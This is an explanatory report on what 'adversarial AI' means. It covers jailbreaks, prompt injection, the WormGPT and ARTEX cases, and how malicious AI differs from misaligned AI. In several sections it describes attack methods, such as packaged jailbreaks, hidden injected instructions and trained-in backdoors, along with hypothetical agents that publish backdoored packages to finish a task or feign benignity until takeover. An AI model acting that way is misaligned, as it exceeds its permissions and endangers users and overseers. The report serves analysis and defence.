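# Adversarial AI: systems built or used to attack computers, steal data and manipulate public opinion

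## What does "adversarial AI" mean?

"Adversarial AI" is a loose name for artificial intelligence used for hostile purposes, such as breaking into computer networks, stealing data or spreading covert propaganda. Journalists and policy writers often use the term this way. In security research, it usually means attacks on AI, in which somebody tricks a model, corrupts it or extracts its secrets. In one American bill, it means any AI from a hostile country, whatever the system does.

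### AI as target, AI as means

Most spam filters are machine-learning systems that learn from messages people have labelled as spam or legitimate mail and sort new messages accordingly. A spammer who studies how such a filter behaves and words an advertisement so that the filter lets it through has attacked an AI model, possibly without using any AI. Another spammer might ask a large language model (an AI model that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write) for a thousand versions of a fraudulent email in fluent Danish. In this case AI is the tool and the people who open the email are the target, whether or not their filter uses AI.

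Some security researchers call the attack on the filter "adversarial AI" and the machine-written fraud "offensive AI". Both terms apply when one AI attacks another, for example if the Danish-speaking model keeps rewriting its email until a learned filter accepts it.

Researchers have studied attacks on machine-learning models for about twenty years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. According to the guide, the attacks studied in this field all exploit the fact that these systems learn statistically from data. An attacker can add altered examples to the training data (poisoning) or alter the input to a finished model (evasion), for example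 by doctoring a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Other attackers query a model to recover private training data or to copy the model itself. The field also studies defences, but the guide reports that developers mostly adopt them because they seem to work. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, whereas no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

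Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, also define "adversarial AI" narrowly, as attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in machine-learning models. They discuss phishing and malicious code separately, as things people might do with an assistant's help, because an ordinary cyberattack typically exploits a bug or a human mistake in code, while an adversarial attack exploits something inherent in the way the model works. But even they don't use the term consistently. Shortly after giving the definition, they use it for AI that carries out attacks, warning that attackers may build "adversarial AI agents" trained to find ways past an assistant's safety mechanisms.

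### Rival usages

The term "offensive AI" is no more stable. *Graph of Effort* (2025), a paper on judging which software flaws attackers could exploit most easily with AI, uses it for both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) makes the same distinction and counts deepfakes and propaganda as attacks that use AI. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) broadens the term differently, to include any AI that people design or use to conduct attacks, exploit vulnerabilities or disrupt "systems and societies". Its examples range from automated hacking tools to autonomous weapons.

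The security industry uses the term differently. The September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a recurring report from the company's team that follows hackers and spies, was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI". It covers attackers' misuse of AI, including Google's own Gemini, which is nearly the reverse of what NIST's guide covers. Security analysts call any attacker an "adversary", which is probably why they describe whatever attackers do as "adversarial". The tracker's May 2026 edition, for example, refers to hackers' working methods as "adversarial workflows".

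In politics, "adversarial AI" can also mean AI that comes from a foreign adversary. The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a bill that U.S. Representative Moolenaar introduced in the House in June 2025, would require a federal council to list any AI that "a foreign adversary" produces or develops. Agencies would then have to consider removing listed products, with exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. The adversaries are currently North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Because this meaning depends on who makes the AI rather than what it does, it would include a harmless translation program from a Chinese company but not a model that an American criminal had trained to write ransomware.

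From here on, "adversarial AI" means AI that someone deliberately builds or uses to cause harm, wherever it comes from. "Adversarial machine learning" means attacks on models and defences against those attacks. "Offensive AI" is the part of adversarial AI that violates a target's security or privacy, which excludes most propaganda.

This report uses the term this way mainly because attacks on models already have a good name, backed by a standards body, while AI-assisted break-ins, data theft and propaganda have no agreed collective name. These harms also fall largely on people who may never have used an AI system, so terms centred on the model's weaknesses describe them badly. The drawback is that anyone who searches the technical literature with this meaning in mind will often find papers about fooling image classifiers.

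### Models, agents and safeguards

A **large language model** learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce text in response to a request, called a prompt. Current models also write computer code and operate software. People normally use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes components such as a chat window and content filters.

An **AI agent** is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks on its own. For example, an agent can reorganise a folder of files, while a chatbot can only describe how to do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on connected systems as the main difference from earlier generative AI.

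Who holds the model matters a great deal. A company can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send requests, or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, called an **open-weight model**. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability. They also stress that a developer cannot undo a release, because other people already have copies.

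**Safeguards** are the measures that providers take against misuse. A provider can train a model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and ban customers. If the model's weights are released, refusal training remains in the model, although further training can remove it. Account monitoring and bans work only when the provider runs the service, so they offer no protection when someone runs a downloaded copy.

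A **jailbreak** is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. It belongs to adversarial machine learning because it attacks a model, but it is often only the first step in attacking someone else. For example, a criminal might jailbreak a chatbot and then have it write malware (harmful software). Vassilev and colleagues cover this with a category they call "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. Many real cases of adversarial AI start this way, which is one more reason people confuse the term's two meanings.

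In a **prompt injection**, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack works because the system combines its designer's instructions with outside text, and the model may treat a sentence in that text as a command. An assistant with access to someone's inbox might forward private messages because an incoming email contained an instruction to do so. In its glossary, NIST also uses the term for instructions that a user types in directly, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". Unlike a jailbreak, which the system's own user carries out, a hidden injection typically makes the user a victim.

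### Intrusions, breaches and influence operations

**Penetration testing** is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system in order to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The tester uses much the same techniques as a criminal, and what separates them is the owner's permission. Software for the job is therefore a standard example of a dual-use tool, one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Gabriel and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI assistants were already automating parts of penetration testing, and warned that the same assistants could let novices find and exploit flaws without deep technical knowledge. (Tools that sellers market directly to criminals are a different matter.)

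An unauthorised break-in, or **intrusion**, usually passes through several stages, though real attackers skip some and repeat others:

- Reconnaissance: the attackers gather information about the target and look for weak points or valuable assets.
- Initial access: they get in, perhaps with a stolen password, through phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up sensitive data), or through a flaw in the software. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, it is a "zero-day" vulnerability.
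- Expansion: they acquire more powerful permissions, move from one machine to others, and try to make sure they can return.
- Action on the target: they copy data out, which security people call exfiltration, or they do damage. Ransomware, for example, locks the victim's files until somebody pays.

"Hackers used AI" can mean that a chatbot polished the phishing email, or that agents handled every stage from reconnaissance to exfiltration while a person checked in occasionally. An agentic offensive framework is software that directs one or more agents through the stages of a break-in. Even when an attack is fully automated, the same attackers might have managed nearly as well without AI. Uplift is the difference between what they achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the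 standard way to measure uplift, which is to compare people who attempt a task with an AI model against a baseline, such as people who have only the internet.

A **data breach** is unauthorised access to protected data, or unauthorised disclosure of it. An intrusion can lead to a breach, but some intruders never reach any valuable data. A breach can also happen without an intruder, such as when an employee emails a customer list to the wrong address.

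An **influence operation** is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. For example, a government might run hundreds of fake local accounts instead of arguing its case under its own name, which would be ordinary persuasion. Influence operations don't require breaking into a computer, so definitions based on network security tend to miss them. Gabriel and colleagues expected AI to affect these operations mainly by making them cheaper, since propagandists once had to hire people who spoke the target population's language. They also described how whoever controls a popular AI assistant could nudge its users' decisions in a chosen direction, which might break no law and might never be noticed by the users.

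### What "deliberate" leaves out

Plenty of harm from AI involves no adversary. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Vassilev and colleagues similarly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy, which cause failures without an attacker, from their work on attacks on models.

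Suppose a hospital has a chatbot for patients. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common drug, it has malfunctioned. If it shows one patient another's file because the hospital connected it to medical records without any check on who was asking, the hospital has been negligent and a data breach has occurred. Neither case is adversarial AI. If an outsider discovers the missing check and manipulates the chatbot into releasing ten thousand files, that is an attack on a model, and therefore adversarial machine learning. If the outsider uses an AI agent to manipulate the chatbot, the attack is also adversarial AI.

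The hospital was equally careless in both breaches, but only one counts as adversarial AI, because in that one somebody set out to do harm and used AI to do it. By the same test, a misaligned system, one that pursues aims or takes actions its developers and users did not intend, falls outside the definition even when its behaviour on a network looks exactly like an attacker's.

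## Can an AI system be harmful by design, or only by use?

One programmer might build an AI agent to break into banks. Another might build one to help banks find their own weaknesses, and a thief might then download it and use it to rob a bank. Robbing a bank with either agent is adversarial AI, but it is much less clear that both programmers made a harmful system. The answer affects whom to blame and whether withdrawing the software would help.

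### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt to classify dangerous AI systems in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorted them by what made them dangerous and by whether this happened before or after deployment, when people start to use a system. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the environment, or the system's own changes to itself, which he labels "independently".

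| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone writes an intelligent computer virus, or sabotages a system during development | Someone orders a safe system to do harm, or hacks it |
| By mistake | The designers give the system the wrong goal or leave a bug in its code | The system misunderstands a command, or follows a badly thought-out one |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
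| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own as it grows | A superhuman system discards its safety constraints, or acts benign until it can take over |

Adversarial AI belongs among the systems that are dangerous before deployment. Yampolskiy includes cyberweapons in this group, along with programs that commit crimes for their creator so that the creator can avoid legal responsibility. The same category covers an employee who secretly alters a company's software and an outsider who feeds that software unsafe training data.

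A small change after deployment can be enough to make an AI system harmful. Flipping a plus to a minus in the formula that scores a medical system's results might make it try to maximise cancer cases instead of curing cancer. Yampolskiy also thought it quite likely that off-the-shelf AI needing only a goal from its user would appear, an architecture he called "just add goals". Anyone could then use a safe product for crime by giving it a criminal goal.

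Yampolskiy acknowledged that the boundaries are blurred, since a system can acquire bad properties at both stages and many problems fit several cells.

### Is deliberate design the worst case?

Most AI safety work at the time dealt with badly designed systems, but Yampolskiy argued that deliberately malevolent design was the more important problem. Sceptics of AI risk often replied that the predicted failures were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in practice. That reply doesn't apply to a system built to be dangerous. A malicious designer can also deliberately include any flaw that might otherwise arise by accident. Yampolskiy therefore concluded that malevolent AI is both the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

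The answer to the sceptics is persuasive, because we can expect criminals to use a capable machine to rob a bank without having a theory of how machines might develop bad goals.

The argument about flaws is weaker. At most, it shows that the worst deliberate system would be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. Even that holds only if the malicious designer has equally capable technology and knows how to reproduce the flaw. Developers often can't explain why a model fails, which makes the failure hard to reproduce on purpose. People outside the leading companies also tend to work with less capable models, since open-weight models lag behind the most advanced ones.

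The worst case is also a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Suppose criminals build a thousand malicious systems on second-rate models, while a leading company makes one serious mistake in software that hospitals in forty countries rely on. The mistake could easily do more damage than all thousand malicious systems. Comparing the expected harm would require estimates of how often each kind of system appears, how capable it is and how many people depend on it, and the taxonomy includes none of these.

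Most criminals wouldn't want an AI system with every possible flaw. A ransomware gang needs software that follows orders and leaves the victim able to pay. An agent that ignored instructions or used up all the available computing power would cause problems for the gang too.

The claim about defence is stronger, because an attacker who meets a new defence tries something else, while a bug doesn't change as engineers look for it. But Yampolskiy's own taxonomy includes an exception, a superhuman system that passes every test for years while waiting to take over. Such a system would be hard to defend against for much the same reason, even with no malicious human involved.

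### Who would build one?

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI on purpose. Six of them want power, money or an advantage over rivals: armies, governments, corporations, criminals, malicious hackers and "villains" who hope to take over the world. Three others are doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in history, and depressed people looking to die "by AI". The list ends with people who deny that AI is risky and therefore ignore precautions, and with unethical safety researchers who build dangerous systems to justify their own funding.

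Pistono and Yampolskiy meant the list as a sample, and they didn't estimate how many such people exist or how capable they are. The list also stretches the idea of purpose by including people who skip precautions because they believe AI is safe. They don't intend any harm, and belong in the "by mistake" row of the earlier taxonomy. Most of those who do intend harm want something that requires the rest of the world to keep working, which counts against treating the most destructive machine imaginable as the typical product of malice.

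The paper also argues that closed-source software helps malicious builders work without oversight, because outsiders can't inspect its code. But it concedes that widely published code could let people with little technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and that the solution is unclear. Ten years later, ARTEX, an openly published hacking framework, posed this second problem in practice.

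### Four routes to a harmful system

The security company Trend Micro uses a simpler classification, which divides what it calls "rogue AI" into malicious, subverted and accidental. Attackers design malicious rogue AI themselves. Subverted rogue AI is a service that somebody else deployed and attackers have taken over. Accidental rogue AI goes wrong because of a bug or design flaw, like an internal help chatbot that answers a question about career development with colleagues' confidential salaries. Trend Micro recommends data and network protection against malicious systems, authorisation checks and content filters against subversion, and close monitoring of resources against accidents.

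This classification has no obvious place for an attacker who downloads somebody else's legitimate software and runs it on their own computer, because the attacker neither designed the system nor took over anyone's service. A more useful classification separates four ways in which a person who intends harm can obtain an AI system: build it, buy a general model that someone has stripped of its safeguards, use a dual-use tool for an attack, or hijack someone else's system.

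Trend Micro gives an example of a **purpose-built** system. An attacker puts a small language model on a victim's computer, disguised as a system update. On a quick inspection it looks like a chatbot, but it reads the victim's emails, documents and browsing history, picks out what the attacker would want, and sends back only that. This makes it less conspicuous than malware that copies everything. The language model itself could be ordinary. The system is harmful by design because its maker combined the model with a disguise, secret access to files and a way to send data to the attacker.

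With a **hijacked** system, neither the designer nor the owner intends harm. In another of Trend Micro's examples, people install a supposed privacy program called TrojanVPN, which searches their computers for credentials to AI services. Its operators can then sell this access to fraudsters, who use it to produce phishing messages and deepfakes. Attackers can also take control of somebody else's system through prompt injection or poisoned training data.

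Some hijacked AI systems are only targets, such as a hospital chatbot that an outsider manipulates into releasing patients' files. If the outsider also makes the chatbot send those patients fake bills, the chatbot becomes a means of attacking them, and the case counts as adversarial AI too.

### What was behind the WormGPT name

The best-known **stripped and resold** model is WormGPT. In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext described the chatbot, which was for sale on a hacking forum. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and further trained on data about malware. SlashNext had it write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and found the result persuasive. The seller closed the service the following month, after it attracted press attention.

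Other sellers then used the name WormGPT. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two newer services with that name. Its researchers extracted the chatbots' hidden instructions and concluded that both ran on existing models. One used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its usual restrictions. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

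"Stripped of safeguards" therefore overstates what was done to some of these products. The seller of the Grok version had packaged a jailbreak, and its customers still depended on xAI, which could detect the abuse and close the account. Mistral has no such control over a copy of Mixtral on a criminal's own computer.

The services that researchers can find and test may not be typical, however. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, found references to criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). That count measures discussion rather than use, and may include advertisements and repeated posts. But Flashpoint also reported that many of the tools had disappeared from public view because criminals were privately running custom models without guardrails. If so,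 researchers can learn little about the tools that more capable criminals use by studying products sold under names like WormGPT.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is a **dual-use tool** that attackers adopted almost at once. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Its open-source licence allowed anyone to use, modify and redistribute it legally.

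*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a report from Talos, the threat-research team of the networking company Cisco, outlines how ARTEX works. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The software records their findings and progress in a shared graph, which serves as a map of the target. The operator has relatively little to do after setting the target and objective, so Yampolskiy's "just add goals" is a fair description of ARTEX.

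ARTEX contains no AI model of its own, so the operator has to connect one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice of November 2026 on the models attackers chose. Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which was capable and fairly cheap. It also showed no observable guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing. The same framework might get much less done with a model that refused more often.

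Autumn-27 had earlier published ScopeSentry, a program that maps an organisation's internet-facing computers and scans them for vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, regards ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that earlier work. In September 2026 ARTEX won a contest that the Chinese technology company Baidu held for "red team" agents, which imitate attackers in order to test defences. The security company Wiz reported the win, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026).

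Criminals were using ARTEX by August at the latest, according to the FBI. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked it to data theft from South Korean financial institutions. The next day its developer, Autumn-27, withdrew it "given the misuse of the tool", according to a Reuters translation in The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions or support. Autumn-27 said the tool was meant to help organisations test and improve their security, opposed any illegal use and disclaimed responsibility for it.

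The project's page then disappeared from GitHub. The site shows the same error for deleted and private projects, so outsiders can't tell whether Autumn-27 kept the code. The disappearance made little difference to anyone who already had a copy. GitHub users can duplicate, or fork, a public project with one click. One surviving fork is labeled a continuously maintained open-source version, and another is an English translation. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled samples and sorted them into 11 families built on the same core, some under new names. There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither the FBI nor Google has named its seller.

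Wiz put the number of forks at more than 12,000 by the day of the withdrawal. That is hard to reconcile with the FBI's estimate that ARTEX had only 1,500 to 2,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), because projects usually have more stars than forks. The true number of copies is uncertain, but copies are easy to find. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Cox spoke to several people who were still offering the code to anyone in late November. Cox's newsletter from the same day, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026), takes its title from a refusal to stop sharing it.

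Counts of running installations vary even more. In early November, Lake's Censys post *ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,465 computers with an ARTEX console visible from the internet. About 650 of these belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which left around 815 separate installations. In December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 exposed consoles, about 90% of which first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub. This is strong evidence that people kept setting up ARTEX after its author withdrew it, but it doesn't prove a tenfold increase in a month, because the December figure counts internet addresses, which may include many duplicates.

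### Is ARTEX a malicious system?

The answer might depend on what the developer designed the system for, what it can do, how people advertise it, how they use it, or what the developer knew.

ARTEX's author describes it as a security tool. ScopeSentry and the Baidu contest lend that account some support, but someone who had written ARTEX for thieves could have published the same statement. The people who maintain forks may also have a different purpose from the author's, even if the code is identical. Some forks disguise their consoles with innocuous page titles, which could mean that criminals are hiding from investigators or that testers are hiding a powerful tool from criminals.

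A tool's features are easier to check than its maker's motives, but security testers and intruders need mostly the same features. Cisco Talos lists several other frameworks with the same purpose as ARTEX, including PentAGI and HexStrike AI, and found more than 700 PentAGI installations reachable from the internet. A rule against software that automates an entire attack would cover all of these frameworks, including the copies that companies run against their own networks. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and liable to set off alarms, which is slight evidence that it wasn't designed for spies, since someone building a tool for them would presumably have made it quieter.

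Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers is less the number of techniques they use than the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. It gave its maximum risk score, 100, to a spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk ones. Watching for such software therefore makes sense, but it is a poor way to decide which programs are malicious, because an assistant that can write and run code for a software company can also do so for a thief. The suspect in the South Korean attacks used Anthropic's own programming assistant, Claude Code, alongside ARTEX, according to CrowdStrike.

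Marketing is a better test of harmful design for WormGPT than for ARTEX, because advertising a chatbot to criminals largely shows its purpose. The test fails when sellers hide that purpose, since the same product could be sold as an "unrestricted research assistant". Marketing can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. A version of WormGPT that consists of Grok and a jailbreak can do no more than Grok can.

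Nobody has good figures on actual use, although it sounds like a more objective test. Of the 1,465 computers on which Censys found ARTEX, 155, or about a tenth, also had at least one other common attack tool. That doesn't mean a tenth of ARTEX's users are criminals, because one of the tools on Censys's list, Cobalt Strike, is itself a penetration-testing product that attackers have adopted, and a criminal might run ARTEX without any of the listed tools. The scan also missed every installation behind a firewall, where careful testers and criminals would both keep theirs. Cisco Talos concluded that most known users were profit-seeking criminals or groups with links to China, but its analysts look for attackers and have little reason to notice a consultant who tests a client's network with permission.

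Even with better figures, someone would still have to decide how much misuse is too much. Judging ARTEX by those figures could also mean, oddly, that it was harmless in July and malicious by September, even though its code hadn't changed.

The remaining test is what the author knew. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX a day after CrowdStrike's report, and it is unclear whether the author had learned of the attacks earlier. Anyone who publishes an attack tool can foresee that some people will misuse it, so if foreseeing misuse were enough, every penetration-testing program would be harmful by design. If only knowledge of specific attacks counts, Autumn-27 is less to blame than the people who kept distributing ARTEX after the FBI's warning. This seems a fair judgement of the people, but they all distributed essentially the same software. Even the later distributors may sincerely believe that defenders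 need it.

All of these tests treat ARTEX as a single thing that is either harmful or not. But a working system also needs a model, instructions and a target, and someone with malicious intent can supply any of them. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the designer or operator of a particular system intends harm. The language model disguised as an update is malicious because its designer intended harm. Whether a system that uses ARTEX is malicious usually depends on its operator. A thief who directs a copy at a bank makes it part of a malicious system, while the bank's own testers can use the same copy legitimately.

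At least one version of ARTEX was malicious no matter who ran it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in November that a ready-made package on Docker Hub, a software-sharing site, contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer it ran on. This put a security tester who ran the package in good faith at the same risk as a thief. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, YAC News reports, and 62 exposed installations were running it in early November. The alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

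## What separates a malicious AI system from a misaligned one?

Malicious and misaligned AI systems differ in what people intended, not in what the systems did. Somebody meant the malicious system to cause harm, while the misaligned one did something that neither its developers nor its users intended.

If an AI agent publishes a useful-looking software package with a hidden backdoor and several hundred programmers install it, their computers are equally exposed no matter who was behind it. But the agent might have done this for any of at least four reasons.

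### One package, four explanations

**An attacker ordered it.** Someone, perhaps after jailbreaking a general-purpose agent, tells it to write and publish the package. This is misuse. As with a thief's copy of ARTEX, the operator's intention makes the system malicious, even if the developer tried hard to prevent such use.

**A designer secretly trained the harmful behavior into the system.** A programmer asks for an ordinary package, and the agent adds a backdoor because its designer trained it to. Researchers have trained models to do this in experiments. This system is malicious by design, and its user is a victim. The designer might be a whole company or a single employee who sabotaged the training. If it was an employee, the company is a victim too.

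**An outsider hijacked the agent.** Somebody hides instructions in a web page, and the agent reads and follows them. This is a prompt injection. It counts as adversarial AI because the agent is both a target and a means of attack, like the hospital chatbot that sends patients fake bills. Neither the designer nor the rightful user wanted the agent to do this, but the outsider has in effect become its operator.

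A misaligned AI system can carry out an attack that nobody wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch a file from a server the agent has no permission to enter. The agent works out that a booby-trapped software package would get it in, and publishes one to finish the task. This agent is misaligned but not malicious. Something close to this happened during security tests in 2026.

An intention to cause harm could lie with the designer, the user (including an unauthorized one) or, more controversially, the system itself. The package alone usually won't show whether any of them intended harm. An investigator would also want to see the agent's instructions, everything it had read, and some record of how its developer trained it.

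### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the prevailing approach was to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they had malicious motives. In an accident, a system behaved in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

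Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal, because both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it.

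A rough test for a structural risk is whether changing one person's behaviour would make much difference. If someone else in the same position would have faced the same pressures and probably done the same thing, the cause is at least partly structural.

An apparent accident can have structural causes. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

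The same could be true of the backdoored package. Perhaps the agent's developer skipped a safety check because a competitor was about to release a similar product. That would help explain how the agent was able to attack without being told to, but it wouldn't mean that anybody wanted the attack. Structural causes can also contribute to misuse, so they aren't an alternative to the four explanations.

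### The 2026 report's categories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also sorts risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and manipulation. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and flawed code, and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Malfunctions therefore cover both a chatbot that makes up a quotation and an agent that breaks into a server unasked.

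The first edition, published in 2025, used the same categories and described malfunctions as leading to "unintended harm", according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

"Systemic" risks differ from "structural" ones. In the 2026 report, systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI, and the report covers two of them, disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy. The pressure on Uber's engineers wouldn't count as systemic in this sense. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that pose risks of large-scale harm, which could easily include harm from a deliberate cyberattack.

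Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes such harm. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its actions will lead to harm the developer didn't intend, as when an agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

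Here is how the four explanations for the package fit into these schemes:

| Who wanted the package | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| The designer, secretly | Misuse, if training counts as use | Malicious use, if training counts as use | No clear place |
| An outsider who hijacked the agent | Both misuse and accident | Both malicious use and malfunction | Misuse, if a hijacker counts as a user |
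| Nobody | Accident | Malfunction | Misalignment or mistake |

The secretly trained agent is the hardest to classify. Its user did nothing wrong and it behaved exactly as its designer intended, so it is neither ordinary misuse nor an ordinary accident. The 2026 report counts a system as malfunctioning when it fails to operate as its developer or user intended, which leaves unclear how to classify a system that works as its developer intended but against its user.

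Shah and colleagues' definitions give an odder result, because both misuse and misalignment have to go against the developer's intent. If one rogue employee planted harmful behaviour in an agent, the agent is acting against the company's wishes and could count as misaligned. If the whole company intended the behaviour, the same agent is neither misused nor misaligned. The definitions are therefore unsuitable for a world in which some developers are criminals, though this isn't a serious flaw in a plan that a developer wrote for its own models. Shah and colleagues also say that their risk areas overlap and don't cover everything.

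Some harms can occur even when every system obeys its operator and no one is clearly a villain. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes described one in the discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). In his example, two countries at war each tell a very powerful AI to help them win, and together the AIs kill everybody. Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call this misuse by either side, and neither AI did anything its designers hadn't wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could call the outcome structural, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the 2026 report's categories.

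### Is a misused model aligned?

An agent that publishes a backdoored package on an attacker's orders is doing as it was told. Some people conclude that there is nothing wrong with its alignment. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants.
2. The attacker is the agent's user and wants it to publish the package.
3. The agent tries to publish the package.
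4. Therefore, the agent is aligned.

If this is right, misuse isn't a kind of misalignment, and making AI better aligned won't prevent it. Better alignment might even make misuse worse, since an agent that reliably follows orders is more useful to an attacker.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop this last point for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that person might use it to set up a dictatorship. The would-be dictator needs the AGI to be aligned to some degree, because it has to follow their plan.

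But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse depends on the circumstances. They argue that some approaches to alignment wouldn't, in principle, increase the risk of misuse, but they worry that many current techniques plausibly do. They suggest that the same trade-off might exist for today's AI, with less severe risks on both sides.

Today's attackers may not need an AI agent to follow instructions reliably. An agent that follows them only half the time would be useless for running a country, but an attacker who can use it against a thousand targets doesn't need every attempt to work.

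The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise, and the first is the obvious candidate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung roughly define an aligned system as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want. This definition doesn't settle whose wishes count when designers and users want opposite things, as when an attacker jailbreaks a model that its developer trained to refuse.

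Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reject the first premise in their chapter of the 2024 study of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues. They argue that alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, and they list six ways in which this can happen:

- It favours itself over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve its own goals.
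- It favours itself over society.
- It favours the user over society.
- It favours the developer over the user.
- It favours the developer over society.
- It favours society over the user, for example by unduly limiting the user's freedom in the name of national security.

They add cases in which the system harms the user or society and nobody benefits, such as when it simply breaks.

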